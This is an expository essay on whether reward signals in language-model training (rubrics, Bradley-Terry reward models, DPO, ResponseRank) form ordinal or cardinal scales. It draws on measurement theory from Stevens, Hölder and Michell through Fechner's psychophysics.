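# Whether reward signals in AI training are measurable magnitudes or only ordinal rankings

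## How reward numbers are made, and the kinds of scale they might form

A reward signal is a number that scores a model's output, and training adjusts the model to increase it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that uses such numbers. In a game, the rules set how many points a move earns. Developers now use the same technique on large language models, the systems that generate chatbots' responses. Most of what people want from a chatbot has no predefined points, so developers construct the rewards, very often from people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Psychologists and economists debated in other settings, long before chatbots existed, whether numbers like these are measurements and what they measure.

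A reward model is a neural network that learns from human or AI judgements to give each response a numerical score. If it gives three responses to the same prompt scores of 1, 2 and 4, the third response ranks best and the first worst. The scores are ordinal if only this order counts, in which case 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 400 would have carried the same information. If the sizes of the gaps count too, the scores are cardinal, and the improvement from the second response to the third is twice as large as that from the first to the second. Whether the scores are ordinal or cardinal depends on how they were produced and how they are used.

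### Where the numbers come from

The simplest rewards are set by a designer, who decides, for example, that a passed test earns 1 and a failed test earns 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses the term "verifiable" for such rewards, where a deterministic program checks whether the mathematical answer matches or the tests pass and returns the same score for the same output every time. This consistency makes the score reliable, but it doesn't make it a measure of how good the output is. With only two possible scores, there is one gap between scores and no other gap to compare it with.

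Setting rewards becomes harder when the designer wants to reward a second quality, such as brevity, as well as correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that checking answers automatically "does not by itself determine what to reward or by how much". Someone has to decide how much unnecessary length should offset the reward for a correct answer.

Rubrics bring that decision into the open. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, ticks off one by one. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies the idea to automatic essay scoring and feedback, the reward for a response $\hat{y}$ to a prompt $x$ is the weighted share of satisfied items:

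$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies the item and 0 if it does not. Suppose the rubric has three items with weights 3, 1 and 1. A response that satisfies the heavy item and one light item earns 0.8, and a response that satisfies only the two light items earns 0.4. The first reward is twice the second, but this ratio depends on the chosen weights. If all three items had equal weight, both responses would earn two thirds. The designer also sets the reward sizes in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), where a judge decides only which of two outputs is better, and the method then gives the winner a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one.

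Reward numbers can also come from direct ratings, in which an annotator (the person or model that compares or rates responses) grades a single response, for instance from 1 to 5. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, states that ratings capture magnitude and so classifies them as cardinal feedback, though it adds that annotators use the scales inconsistently. The classification is generous, because numbering the grades does not by itself show that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

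Most developers rely on comparisons instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online introduction, Lambert explains that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a response, so preference data serves as a proxy. Comparing is also easier than writing, since a person can pick the better of two poems without being able to write either. In practice, developers combine different sources of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds together rubric scores, an overall judgement and code-based checks to produce one reward. Any such sum requires a rule for how much a point from one part is worth in points from another.

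### From a comparison to a trained model

The usual method for training a model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the steps in detail.

The process begins with a language model that has already learned to imitate demonstrations written by hired contractors. The model produces several responses to each prompt, and annotators rank four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each comparison records which response the annotator ranked higher, but not by how much.

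The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. That difference is then the log odds that an annotator will choose one response over the other. If three responses score 1, 2 and 4, annotators should prefer the second to the first about 73 per cent of the time, and the third to the second about 88 per cent of the time. The second gap is twice the first in log odds, but this does not settle whether log odds of choice measure how much better one response is than another.

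The zero point of these reward scores is arbitrary. Only differences between scores enter the calculation, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. OpenAI's researchers used this freedom to shift the scores until the human demonstrations averaged 0. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the point by treating two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Each prompt can therefore have its own zero. If a poem scores 4 and an answer about taxes scores 2, comparisons made within each prompt don't show that the poem was better.

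Then comes the reinforcement learning itself. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in this case proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to run freely, this process pushes the model towards text unlike anything the annotators judged, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a term that holds the model near its starting point. Training maximises the average, over prompts and responses, of

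$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A response that has become much more likely than it was at the start has to earn its place with a high score.

Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut through this chain. For any reward function, the model that maximises the objective above has a known form: its probability for each response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Read backwards, the formula recovers the reward from the model:

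$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. This gives a rule for training the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. DPO still uses magnitudes, because the first term on the right, which is calculated from the model's own probabilities, acts as an implicit reward.

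### Four things called the size of a reward

People mean different things when they talk about "how big" a reward is, and following one comparison through this chain helps separate those meanings. An annotator reads two answers to a medical question and thinks one is far better because the other could have hurt somebody. This is the annotator's own judgement, with whatever strength they feel it.

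The interface turns the judgement into a label. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert describes several designs, including an 8-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, which ran from "A much better" to "B much better" with no neutral midpoint. Such a scale records some of the strength of a preference, which a plain choice between A and B does not. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a dangerous medical answer and a slightly duller poem are both recorded only as "rejected".

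If annotators' grades are discarded before training, the reward model's score cannot be a copy of how strongly they preferred one answer to another. Two answers get widely separated scores when the model predicts that nearly all annotators would choose the same one. This can happen because the difference between the answers is serious, or because it is trivial but obvious. If two answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, annotators will almost always pick the clean one, though hardly any of them will care much. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tries to train a reward model whose score differences match the degree of preference on the label.

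Finally, how much a reward changes the language model in training depends on more than the score. In the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from, rewards appear only divided by $\beta$, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that reward models from different training settings can have very different output ranges, but that its PPO experiments were quite robust to this. Those experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in general and 0.0325 with larger reward models. Knowing only that one reward model scores between −1 and 1 and another between −20 and 20 is therefore little help in predicting which will change a language model more.

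Lambert makes a related but broader complaint that the field treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although costs are physical and measurable while preferences are human, relational and unstable. Some confusion between the four sizes is probably harmless in conversation, but it does harm when an argument uses evidence about one of them (annotators agree 90 per cent of the time) to draw a conclusion about another (annotators think the response is much better).

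### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The terms for different kinds of scale come from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, wrote it after a British scientific committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone can measure a sensation. He proposed defining measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classifying scales by how someone could change the numbers and still use them for the same purpose.

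| Scale | Changes it allows | What the changes leave intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any monotone transformation, that is, any change that keeps the order | Which is greater; which item is the median | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Affine transformations: multiply every number by one positive constant, then add another constant | Also the ratio of one difference to another; which group has the higher mean | Temperature in degrees Celsius |
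| Ratio | Multiplication by a positive constant | Also "twice as much" | Length |

(Stevens had a fourth kind, the nominal scale, where numbers are only names, like those on footballers' shirts.) Temperature is an example of the middle row. It makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. But the rise from 10 to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 to 30 °C, and the two are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each.

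On an interval scale, a unit must mean the same thing everywhere, but the values don't have to be evenly spaced. The name "interval scale" has misled people on this point. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, a study of how researchers score search engines, say that the intervals must be "equi-spaced". Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, disagrees and gives a persuasive counterexample. Computers record time as seconds since the start of 1970, and these timestamps form an interval scale because a second is always the same length, even though the events they mark happen at irregular moments. So the spacing of values, whether uneven like 1, 2 and 4 or even like 1, 2 and 3, is no evidence for or against their being an interval scale.

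Ferrante and colleagues use a rule that Adams and co-authors set out in the 1960s, that a statement about measurements is meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the scale. A meaningful statement can still be false. For example, "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

The three responses have scores of 1, 2 and 4. The claim "the third is the best" stays true under any change that keeps the order, including squaring, which gives 1, 4 and 16. "The second gap is twice the first" stays true if we double the scores and add 10, which gives 12, 14 and 18, but squaring makes it false because the gaps become 3 and 12. "The third is four times as good as the first" becomes false if we just add 10 to each score. That claim needs a true zero, and the usual training of a reward model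 does not set one.

Stevens offers a test for doubtful cases. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values, it is not even an interval scale. Reward scores serve more than one purpose, so the same scores can be ordinal in one use and cardinal in another. For picking the best of three responses, the squared scores work just as well. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, rely on this when they argue that a reward model only has to match the true reward up to a monotone transformation. For predicting how often annotators will choose one response over another, squaring the scores changes the forecast for the first pair from 73 per cent to 95. Even doubling them would make that forecast wrong, so for this purpose the unit is fixed and only the zero is free.

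Not everyone accepts that scale types should restrict what people do with numbers. Ferrante and colleagues recount the long dispute, in which the best-known objection is Lord's remark that "the numbers don't remember where they come from". On this view, statistical procedures make assumptions about distributions but not about scales, so people may average any numbers. Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He granted averages of ordinal data a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results, but warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

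Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the dispute to two different aims. Representational measurement is meant to mirror relations among real things, while operational measurement is meant to predict, and can succeed without mirroring anything. A developer who treats the reward model purely as a tool, and judges it by whether the chatbot improves, takes something like the operational position, which is respectable. But that position doesn't justify saying that one response really was twice the improvement another was, because that is a claim about the responses, or about the people who judged them, and the rule applies to it in full.

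### The reversed average

Suppose annotators grade answers as poor, fair, good or excellent. One language model gives a poor answer and an excellent one, and another gives two good ones. The order of the grades doesn't determine which model has the higher average, because that depends on the number assigned to each grade.

| Code for poor, fair, good, excellent | Average of poor and excellent | Average of good and good | Higher average |
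|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 | The steady model |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 5.5 | 3 | The erratic model |

Both codes keep the grades in the same order, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which model has the higher average. If the grades are only ordinal, the two codes are equally legitimate, so "the steady model has the higher average" is not a meaningful statement. Comparing the answers directly does not favor the steady model either. When each of the erratic model's answers is compared with each of the steady model's, the excellent answer wins twice and the poor answer loses twice, so the models tie.

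The example is small but not contrived. Ferrante and colleagues build a similar one from the official sweetness grades of sparkling wine. With one coding of the grades the first of two wineries has the higher average, 14.6 against 14.2. Square the codes and the second winery is far ahead, 534.2 against 305.8. The medians keep their order throughout. And people average grades all the time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey of research on text generation in which 31 of 38 papers using such scales treated the steps as equal, and one gave a justification. (They also prove that averages can reverse a preference when the steps really are equal, but that reversal has a different cause: a 1-to-5 scale rounds away differences within a grade.)

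Training cannot easily avoid relying on the sizes of reward differences, because reinforcement learning maximises average reward over prompts and responses. If a change makes one good answer excellent and another good answer poor, whether the average rises or falls depends on the sizes of the two steps. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that ordinal comparisons cannot settle these trade-offs between prompts, such as fixing a factual error on one versus improving the style on another.

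The two codes in the table differ only in the number for "excellent". With "poor" at 1 and "good" at 3, the two models have equal averages when "excellent" is 5. The erratic model has the higher average if "excellent" is above 5, and the steady model does if it is below. The result therefore depends on whether the step from good to excellent is larger than the step from poor to good, which cannot be learned from ranking the four grades.

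## What makes preference strength a quantity

Asking whether one step in quality is larger than another assumes that such steps have sizes, as steps in length do. In 1901, the German mathematician Otto Hölder set out axioms for the properties length has beyond an order, and *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) restates them as five conditions. If two lengths differ, some third length makes up the difference, so either $a = b + c$ or $b = a + c$. Lengths add up to the same total in any order, $a + b = b + a$, and in any grouping, $a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c$. The last two conditions rule out gaps by requiring that another length lie between any two and that the series of lengths be continuous.

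Hölder proved from these conditions that the ratio $r$ of any two lengths $a$ and $b$ is a positive real number, so $a = r\,b$. If a table is 1.8 metres long, $a$ is the table's length, $b$ is the metre and $r$ is 1.8. On this view, the ratio exists before anyone measures it, and measuring means finding or estimating it. The claim that an attribute has this structure is a hypothesis that could be false. For length, people can check part of the hypothesis by hand. If a rod exactly spans two shorter rods laid end to end, it must still span them after they swap places.

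### Rods, minerals and loud noises

Norman Campbell, a Cambridge physicist, made this sort of handling central to his theory of measurement, which Reese (1943) sets out step by step in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*. The measurer chooses a rod and calls it 1, lays it end to end with a matching rod, and calls a rod that matches the pair 2. Joining two 2s gives a 4, and so on. The procedure works only if joining behaves like addition. For example, equals joined to equals must always give equals.

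Campbell also required the objects to fall into a consistent order first, and even this can fail. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which others. Some pairs of minerals cannot scratch each other, and so look equally hard, but differ in their ability to scratch a third. Later measurements showed that hardness differs more between 9 and 10 on the scale than between 1 and 9.

Nobody can add two sensations by laying them end to end, as we can with lengths, or combine two poems to get one twice as good. The Ferguson Committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, whose disagreement preceded Stevens's paper, divided in its final report of 1940 over whether sensations could be measured without such addition. Its test case was Stevens's loudness scale. The members who were not psychologists agreed that such methods were not scientific measurement, because nobody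 had shown that sensations add. The physicist Guild complained that calling them measurement "debases the coinage of verbal intercourse". Some members, perhaps all, admitted that new facts might change their minds, though they thought that no experimental method then in general use could establish those facts.

Some attributes in physics also fail the requirement that quantities add when objects are physically joined. Temperature is one, since two cups of water at 20 °C are still at 20 °C when poured together. Campbell had a separate category, derived measurement, for attributes that people measure through other attributes. Michell concludes more broadly from temperature and density that additive structure is a matter of theory and that the evidence for it can be entirely indirect.

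### Adding up the gaps

Unlike responses, the gaps between them can be joined end to end. The gap from $a$ to $b$ and the gap from $b$ to $c$ together make the gap from $a$ to $c$. The main reply to the committee builds on this. It comes from the representational theory of measurement, which does not require addition to be one of the relations that the numbers represent. *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), by Suppes and Zinnes, covered systems of differences as well as systems like length, and *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, gave the theory its standard treatment.

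Let $ab$ stand for the strength of the preference for $a$ over $b$. It is negative if $b$ is the better response, and $aa$ is no preference at all. Then $ab \succsim cd$ means that the preference for $a$ over $b$ is at least as strong as the preference for $c$ over $d$, and $\sim$ means that two preferences are equally strong. An annotator's answers to all questions of this form fit an interval scale if they satisfy these axioms:

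| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The annotator can compare any two strengths, and the comparisons never go round in a circle | $ab \succsim cd$ or $cd \succsim ab$; if $ab \succsim cd$ and $cd \succsim ef$, then $ab \succsim ef$ |
| Reversal | Turning both pairs round reverses the comparison | If $ab \succsim cd$, then $dc \succsim ba$ |
| Adjacent gaps | Larger parts make a larger whole | If $ab \succsim a'b'$ and $bc \succsim b'c'$, then $ac \succsim a'c'$ |
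| Solvability | Some response marks off a copy of a smaller gap inside a larger one, from either end | If $ab \succsim cd \succsim aa$, there are $x$ and $y$ with $ax \sim cd \sim yb$ |
| Archimedean | No gap is infinitely large compared with another | If $a_{i+1}a_i \sim a_2a_1 \not\sim a_1a_1$ for every $i$, and the whole sequence stays within a fixed gap, the sequence is finite |

If the axioms hold, there is a function $u$ that gives every response a score such that

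$$ab \succsim cd \iff u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d)$$

Any other function $v$ that does this has the form $v = k\,u + m$, with $k$ positive. Because $u$ is unique up to these positive affine transformations, the scores form an interval scale.

The numbers come from counting equal steps, with a small gap between responses as the unit. Solvability guarantees a response one unit better than the worst, then another one unit better than that, and the Archimedean axiom guarantees that finitely many steps reach the best. The axiom on adjacent gaps ensures that five steps make the same total gap wherever they start. A smaller unit gives finer scores. This is Campbell's procedure with gaps in place of rods, and the only free choices are which response gets 0 and which gap counts as 1. The annotator only has to judge which of two preferences is stronger, not give a number. Purely ordinal judgements can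 therefore produce a cardinal scale, provided that people rank the gaps as well as the responses.

### Answers that no scale can fit

The axiom on adjacent gaps is the easiest to test on reward labels. An annotator might compare three answers to one prompt ($a$, $b$ and $c$) and three to another ($a'$, $b'$ and $c'$), grading each preference as slight, moderate or strong.

| Comparison | First prompt | Second prompt |
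|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | Moderate | Slight |
| Middle over worst | Moderate | Slight |
| Best over worst | Moderate | Strong |

As rankings, these answers are faultless. On each prompt the best answer beats the middle one, the middle one beats the worst, and the best beats the worst. But no scores reproduce the strengths. Any such scores would have to satisfy

$$u(a) - u(b) > u(a') - u(b') \quad\text{and}\quad u(b) - u(c) > u(b') - u(c')$$

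and adding the two lines gives $u(a) - u(c) > u(a') - u(c')$. The annotator's grades for best over worst go the other way. The contradiction doesn't depend on which numbers anyone tries, so no interval scale exists for these answers, although an ordinal one does.

Someone could plausibly answer like this. On the first prompt, $a$ might be more accurate than $b$, and $b$ more polite than $c$, but an annotator comparing $a$ with $c$ might think only about accuracy. The answers to the second prompt might run to 300, 350 and 400 words, and the annotator might barely notice 50 extra words but find 100 annoying.

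A serious test would need the grades to differ, as they do here, because two preferences with the same grade may not be equally strong. People also make mistakes, so the tester has to repeat questions and estimate how many violations carelessness alone would produce. Passing wouldn't be conclusive, because in a finite set of responses longer chains of gaps can conflict even when this axiom holds throughout. A computer can check for such conflicts by treating each answer as an inequality and looking for scores that satisfy them all. Michell describes a version of the test in which people who judge both pairs of adjacent differences equal must also judge the combined differences equal.

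A test of whether preference strengths add up must use the annotators' answers, not the reward model's scores. Differences between numbers always add up, so the scores would pass whatever the annotators had said.

### What a few comparisons can settle

The uniqueness result relies on having many responses. With only a few, the order of the gaps doesn't fully determine the scores, though it narrows them more than one might expect. For the four grades in the example of the steady and erratic models, with "poor" set at 0 and "excellent" at 100, the ranking alone allows "good" to lie anywhere between "fair" and 100.

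Suppose annotators rank the steps and find that good to excellent is the largest, fair to good the next, and poor to fair the smallest. The largest of three steps must be more than a third of the total, so "good" lies below 66.7. The smallest must be less than a third, so "fair" lies below 33.3. If annotators also find that the whole rise from poor to good is larger than the step from good to excellent, then "good" lies above 50, which places it between 50 and 66.7.

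The reversed average depended on that last comparison too, so the steady model now has the higher average under every set of numbers consistent with the annotators' answers. Equalities narrow the range faster than inequalities do. If the three steps were equal, "good" would be at exactly 66.7. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) examines, in general, when such equalities and inequalities determine the gaps in a finite list.

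### Michell's charge against psychology

All this helps only if somebody checks whether people's judgements have the required structure. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued for decades that psychologists mostly don't. He distinguishes the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures that produce numbers for it. On his account, psychologists since Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, have skipped the first task, and Stevens later gave them an excuse by defining measurement as assigning numerals by a rule. Michell found 44 books that defined measurement in the psychology library of one European university. Of their definitions, 39 followed Stevens's pattern and none resembled the one physicists use.

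One of his examples also applies to reward models. Suppose scores on a test predict who will succeed in a training course. That is useful, but it does not show that the test measures an ability, let alone one with additive structure. Why the scores predict success is a further question. Likewise, a reward model might pick the annotators' favourite response three times out of four even if response quality were purely ordinal.

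Michell later called psychometrics, the field that builds such tests, a pathological science. *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000) defines the term as accepting a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it, then ignoring the failure to test it. The label is harsh, and Michell's own earlier paper lists a small but continuous series of experiments on the question from the 1930s to the 1980s. That paper also mentions a less damning explanation for the neglect from a commentator, Cliff, who blamed difficult mathematics, a lack of demonstrated results and the problem of handling error.

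*Why psychometrics is not pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) is the reply to Michell that matters most for reward models. Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend item response models, which predict the chance that a person answers a test question correctly. In the simplest of these models, that chance is a logistic function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. They accept that Michell's arguments are relevant to older test theory but think them largely irrelevant to item response models. In their view, the models use probabilities because real answers contain error, not because anyone stopped thinking critically. They also argue that item response models can't be used to test the quantitative hypothesis in isolation.

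Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) that he had accused psychometricians, not their models, of pathological science, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science* (2008), he maintained that psychometricians using item response models had still not seriously tested the hypothesis that the attributes they study are quantitative.

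Michell's argument is the stronger one for reward models. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that people's answers are noisy, and that a test that treated every mistake as a refutation would be useless. But choosing a probabilistic model does not supply the missing evidence that preference strength is a quantity. A developer who fits Bradley-Terry scores to annotators' choices gets numerical differences between scores whether or not the annotators' preferences have strengths that add.

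Other critics reject the terms of the debate. *"Are psychological attributes quantitative?" is not an empirical question* argues that the question makes no sense when stated concretely. Michell now criticizes the representational theory too, and in *Representational measurement theory* (2020) he accuses Stevens of having used it to justify, without scrutiny, psychology's ambition to count as a quantitative science. The axioms remain useful whichever philosophy of measurement is right, because no possible set of scores fits the table of moderate, slight and strong preferences.

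### Ranking comparisons by their strength

Asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger takes extra work. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to infer this from other information, such as how quickly an annotator decided or how far several annotators agreed. They assume the axioms of difference measurement without testing them. Citing a 1955 theorem by Suppes and Winet, they list three conditions their method needs to recover an interval scale: response times must correctly order the real gaps in preference between items, these gaps must add consistently, and the set of items must be rich enough.

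The case for response times comes from the drift-diffusion model, in which a person deciding between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up at an average rate $v = k\,(u_a - u_b)$, where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the values of the options and $k$ is the person's sensitivity to the difference, so a larger gap usually means a quicker decision. Experiments on food choices fit this pattern, and people choosing between gambles take longer when they are close to indifferent. However, response times also depend on other factors, such as the person's caution, their tiredness and the length of the texts they have to read. A slow decision can also mean that someone is weighing two options that both matter a great deal to them.

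For this reason Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within groups, such as all the comparisons that one annotator made, and use only the order of the times. An annotator who settles three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds produces a ranking with the quickest at the top. Below them the method places a dummy entry whose strength is always 0. The strength of a real comparison $q$ is the predicted score of the winner minus that of the loser, $s(q) = u(\text{winner}) - u(\text{loser})$, and the chance that it comes top is

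$$P(q \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{s(q)}}{\sum_{q'} e^{s(q')}}$$

where the sum runs over everything in the ranking. If the three strengths are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the quickest comparison comes top about half the time. The same formula, applied to whatever remains, gives the chance of the next place and so on down the list. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed ranking more likely. The dummy entry pushes every winner above its loser, and a group with a single comparison reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

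One ranking can contain comparisons from different prompts, so the method provides some evidence about how the gap between two poems compares in size with the gap between two tax answers. Plain choices within each prompt do not provide this evidence.

To check whether a model has learned the gaps, and not only the order, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson distance correlation. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the true size of each gap with the predicted size:

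$$\text{Corr}\big(\,|u(X) - u(X')|,\; |\hat{u}(X) - \hat{u}(X')|\,\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true score and $\hat{u}$ is the predicted score. Affine transformations don't change the result, and a perfect result is 1. The result doesn't depend on the direction of the preferences, so a model that got every preference backwards but the size of every gap right would also get 1.

The metric needs the true scores, which real datasets don't contain. The proposed substitute is a Bradley-Terry model trained on all the data, but using it assumes that Bradley-Terry differences are the right ones. The metric can also be positive when a model has learned only the order of the responses. If three responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 4, and a model that has learned only their ranks predicts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation across the three pairs is already 0.87. Kaufmann and colleagues take the positive values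 of ordinary Bradley-Terry models as evidence that these models learn some preference strength from plain choices, which may well be true, but positive values don't prove it.

The table gives the results for full training sets in two of the three domains.

| Data | Source of the strength order | Measure | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no noise in choices | Simulated response times | Distance correlation | 0.53 | 0.67 |
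| Synthetic, noisy choices | Simulated response times | Distance correlation | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Synthetic, drift-diffusion | Simulated response times | Distance correlation | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Human preferences | Real response times | RewardBench 2 | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| Human preferences | Strength stated by annotators | RewardBench 2 | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| Human preferences | Agreement among annotators | RewardBench 2 | 52.6% | 55.6% |

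In the synthetic experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues generated items at random, used a random neural network as the true utility function, and simulated both the choices and the response times, including differences in speed between groups. Each model trained on 50 comparisons, and the figures are averages over 100 runs. ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry baseline with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. It also predicted choices 1.4 to 4.4 percentage points more accurately, although response times contain no direct information about which item is better. Shuffling the times cut the distance correlation to 0.27 or less, and ranking all the comparisons together, without groups, left it at 0.33 to 0.42, both below the baseline. These experiments show that the method can recover the sizes of utility gaps from their order when the gaps exist and add up, as they must when a utility function generates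 them.

The human data came from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs with four annotations each, and included real response times. The reward model that used these times scored 47.2 per cent on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, no better than the 47.7 per cent from random strength rankings. Response time correlated only weakly with agreement (−0.05 overall and −0.08 within annotators). Annotators also had to grade and justify their preferences, and the recorded times include that work, so the result is weak evidence about quick decisions made without those tasks.

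Agreement worked much better, scoring 3 points higher than Bradley-Terry and matching its final score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several annotators per pair, while the baseline trained on only one annotator's choice. To check whether this extra information alone explained the gain, Kaufmann and colleagues used the agreement scores as target probabilities in Bradley-Terry training. That added only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, so the ranking itself seems to matter. It is less clear what the ranking measures, since annotators also agree about differences as trivial as a spelling mistake.

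Annotators' own ratings of preference strength, as slight or clear, produced a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. These ratings come closest to the judgement that the axioms describe, but they have only two grades, so the order they give is very coarse. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade to rank against.

The remaining experiments trained simulated robots and a simulated car, using 5,000 pairs of short episodes for each task. Preference strength was the difference in true reward between the two episodes, so the strengths again added up by construction. Without added noise, agents trained on ResponseRank's rewards finished with higher average scores in three of the four tasks and a lower one in the fourth, which used a walking robot. The largest gain was for a swimming robot, from 21 to 168, but with only five runs the standard deviation was 145.

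## Whether the intensity of a feeling can be measured

A simulated robot's preferences have sizes because a programmer assigned them. With human annotators, a natural guess is that the sizes come from feelings, so a dangerous medical answer gets a stronger grade than a dull poem because it alarms the annotator more than the poem bores them. Preference strength would then be felt intensity, meaning how strong a sensation or feeling is for the person who has it. Giovanelli's *The Sensation and the Stimulus* describes how philosophers, psychologists, physicists and mathematicians have disputed since 1860 whether felt intensity can be measured. They argued mostly about the sensations produced by weights, lights and sounds, because an experimenter can control those causes exactly.

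### Fechner's procedure

Fechner's starting point was a finding by the physiologist Ernst Weber. People who lifted two weights in turn with the same hand could tell them apart if the heavier one exceeded the lighter by about a fortieth. Someone who can just tell 41 grams from 40 therefore needs an extra 10 grams at 400 grams, and an extra 100 grams at 4 kilograms. The smallest change that a person detects at a set rate of success is the just noticeable difference. Weber's law states that this difference, $\Delta R$, is a constant fraction of the stimulus $R$ (the weight, light or sound that causes the sensation):

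$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} = c$$

The usual account of how Fechner derived a measure of sensation from this law has five steps, and only the first two are based on observation.

| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At a given weight, a person can just detect an extra fortieth | Measurement, with a conventional success rate |
| 2 | The fraction is the same at other weights | Generalization from measurements, roughly true in the middle range |
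| 3 | Every just noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation | Assumption |
| 4 | A sensation is the sum of the steps that lead up to it | Assumption |
| 5 | Sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus | Mathematics, given steps 2 to 4 |

The last step works like compound interest. Let $R_0$ be the threshold, the weakest stimulus that a person can feel at all. Each just noticeable difference multiplies the stimulus by $1 + c$, so after $n$ of them the stimulus is $R = R_0(1+c)^n$. If every step adds one unit of sensation, the sensation $S$ is simply $n$, and solving for $n$ gives

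$$S = k \log \frac{R}{R_0}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\log(1+c)}$$

If the smallest noticeable increase in weight is one fortieth, as Weber estimated, there are about 28 such steps between 100 and 200 grams and another 28 between 200 and 400. Under Fechner's law, the two increases add equally to the feeling of heaviness, although the second adds twice as many grams.

Changing step 3 changes this result. Suppose each just noticeable difference adds 2.5 per cent to the existing sensation, as some psychologists in the 1880s assumed when they took the added sensation to grow in proportion to the sensation itself. Then 28 of them double the sensation, and going from 200 to 400 grams adds twice as much sensation as going from 100 to 200. Both versions of step 3 fit every observation of what people can and cannot detect, so those observations cannot show whether the second gap in sensation equals the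 first or is twice as large. The scale would be cardinal only if that comparison were settled.

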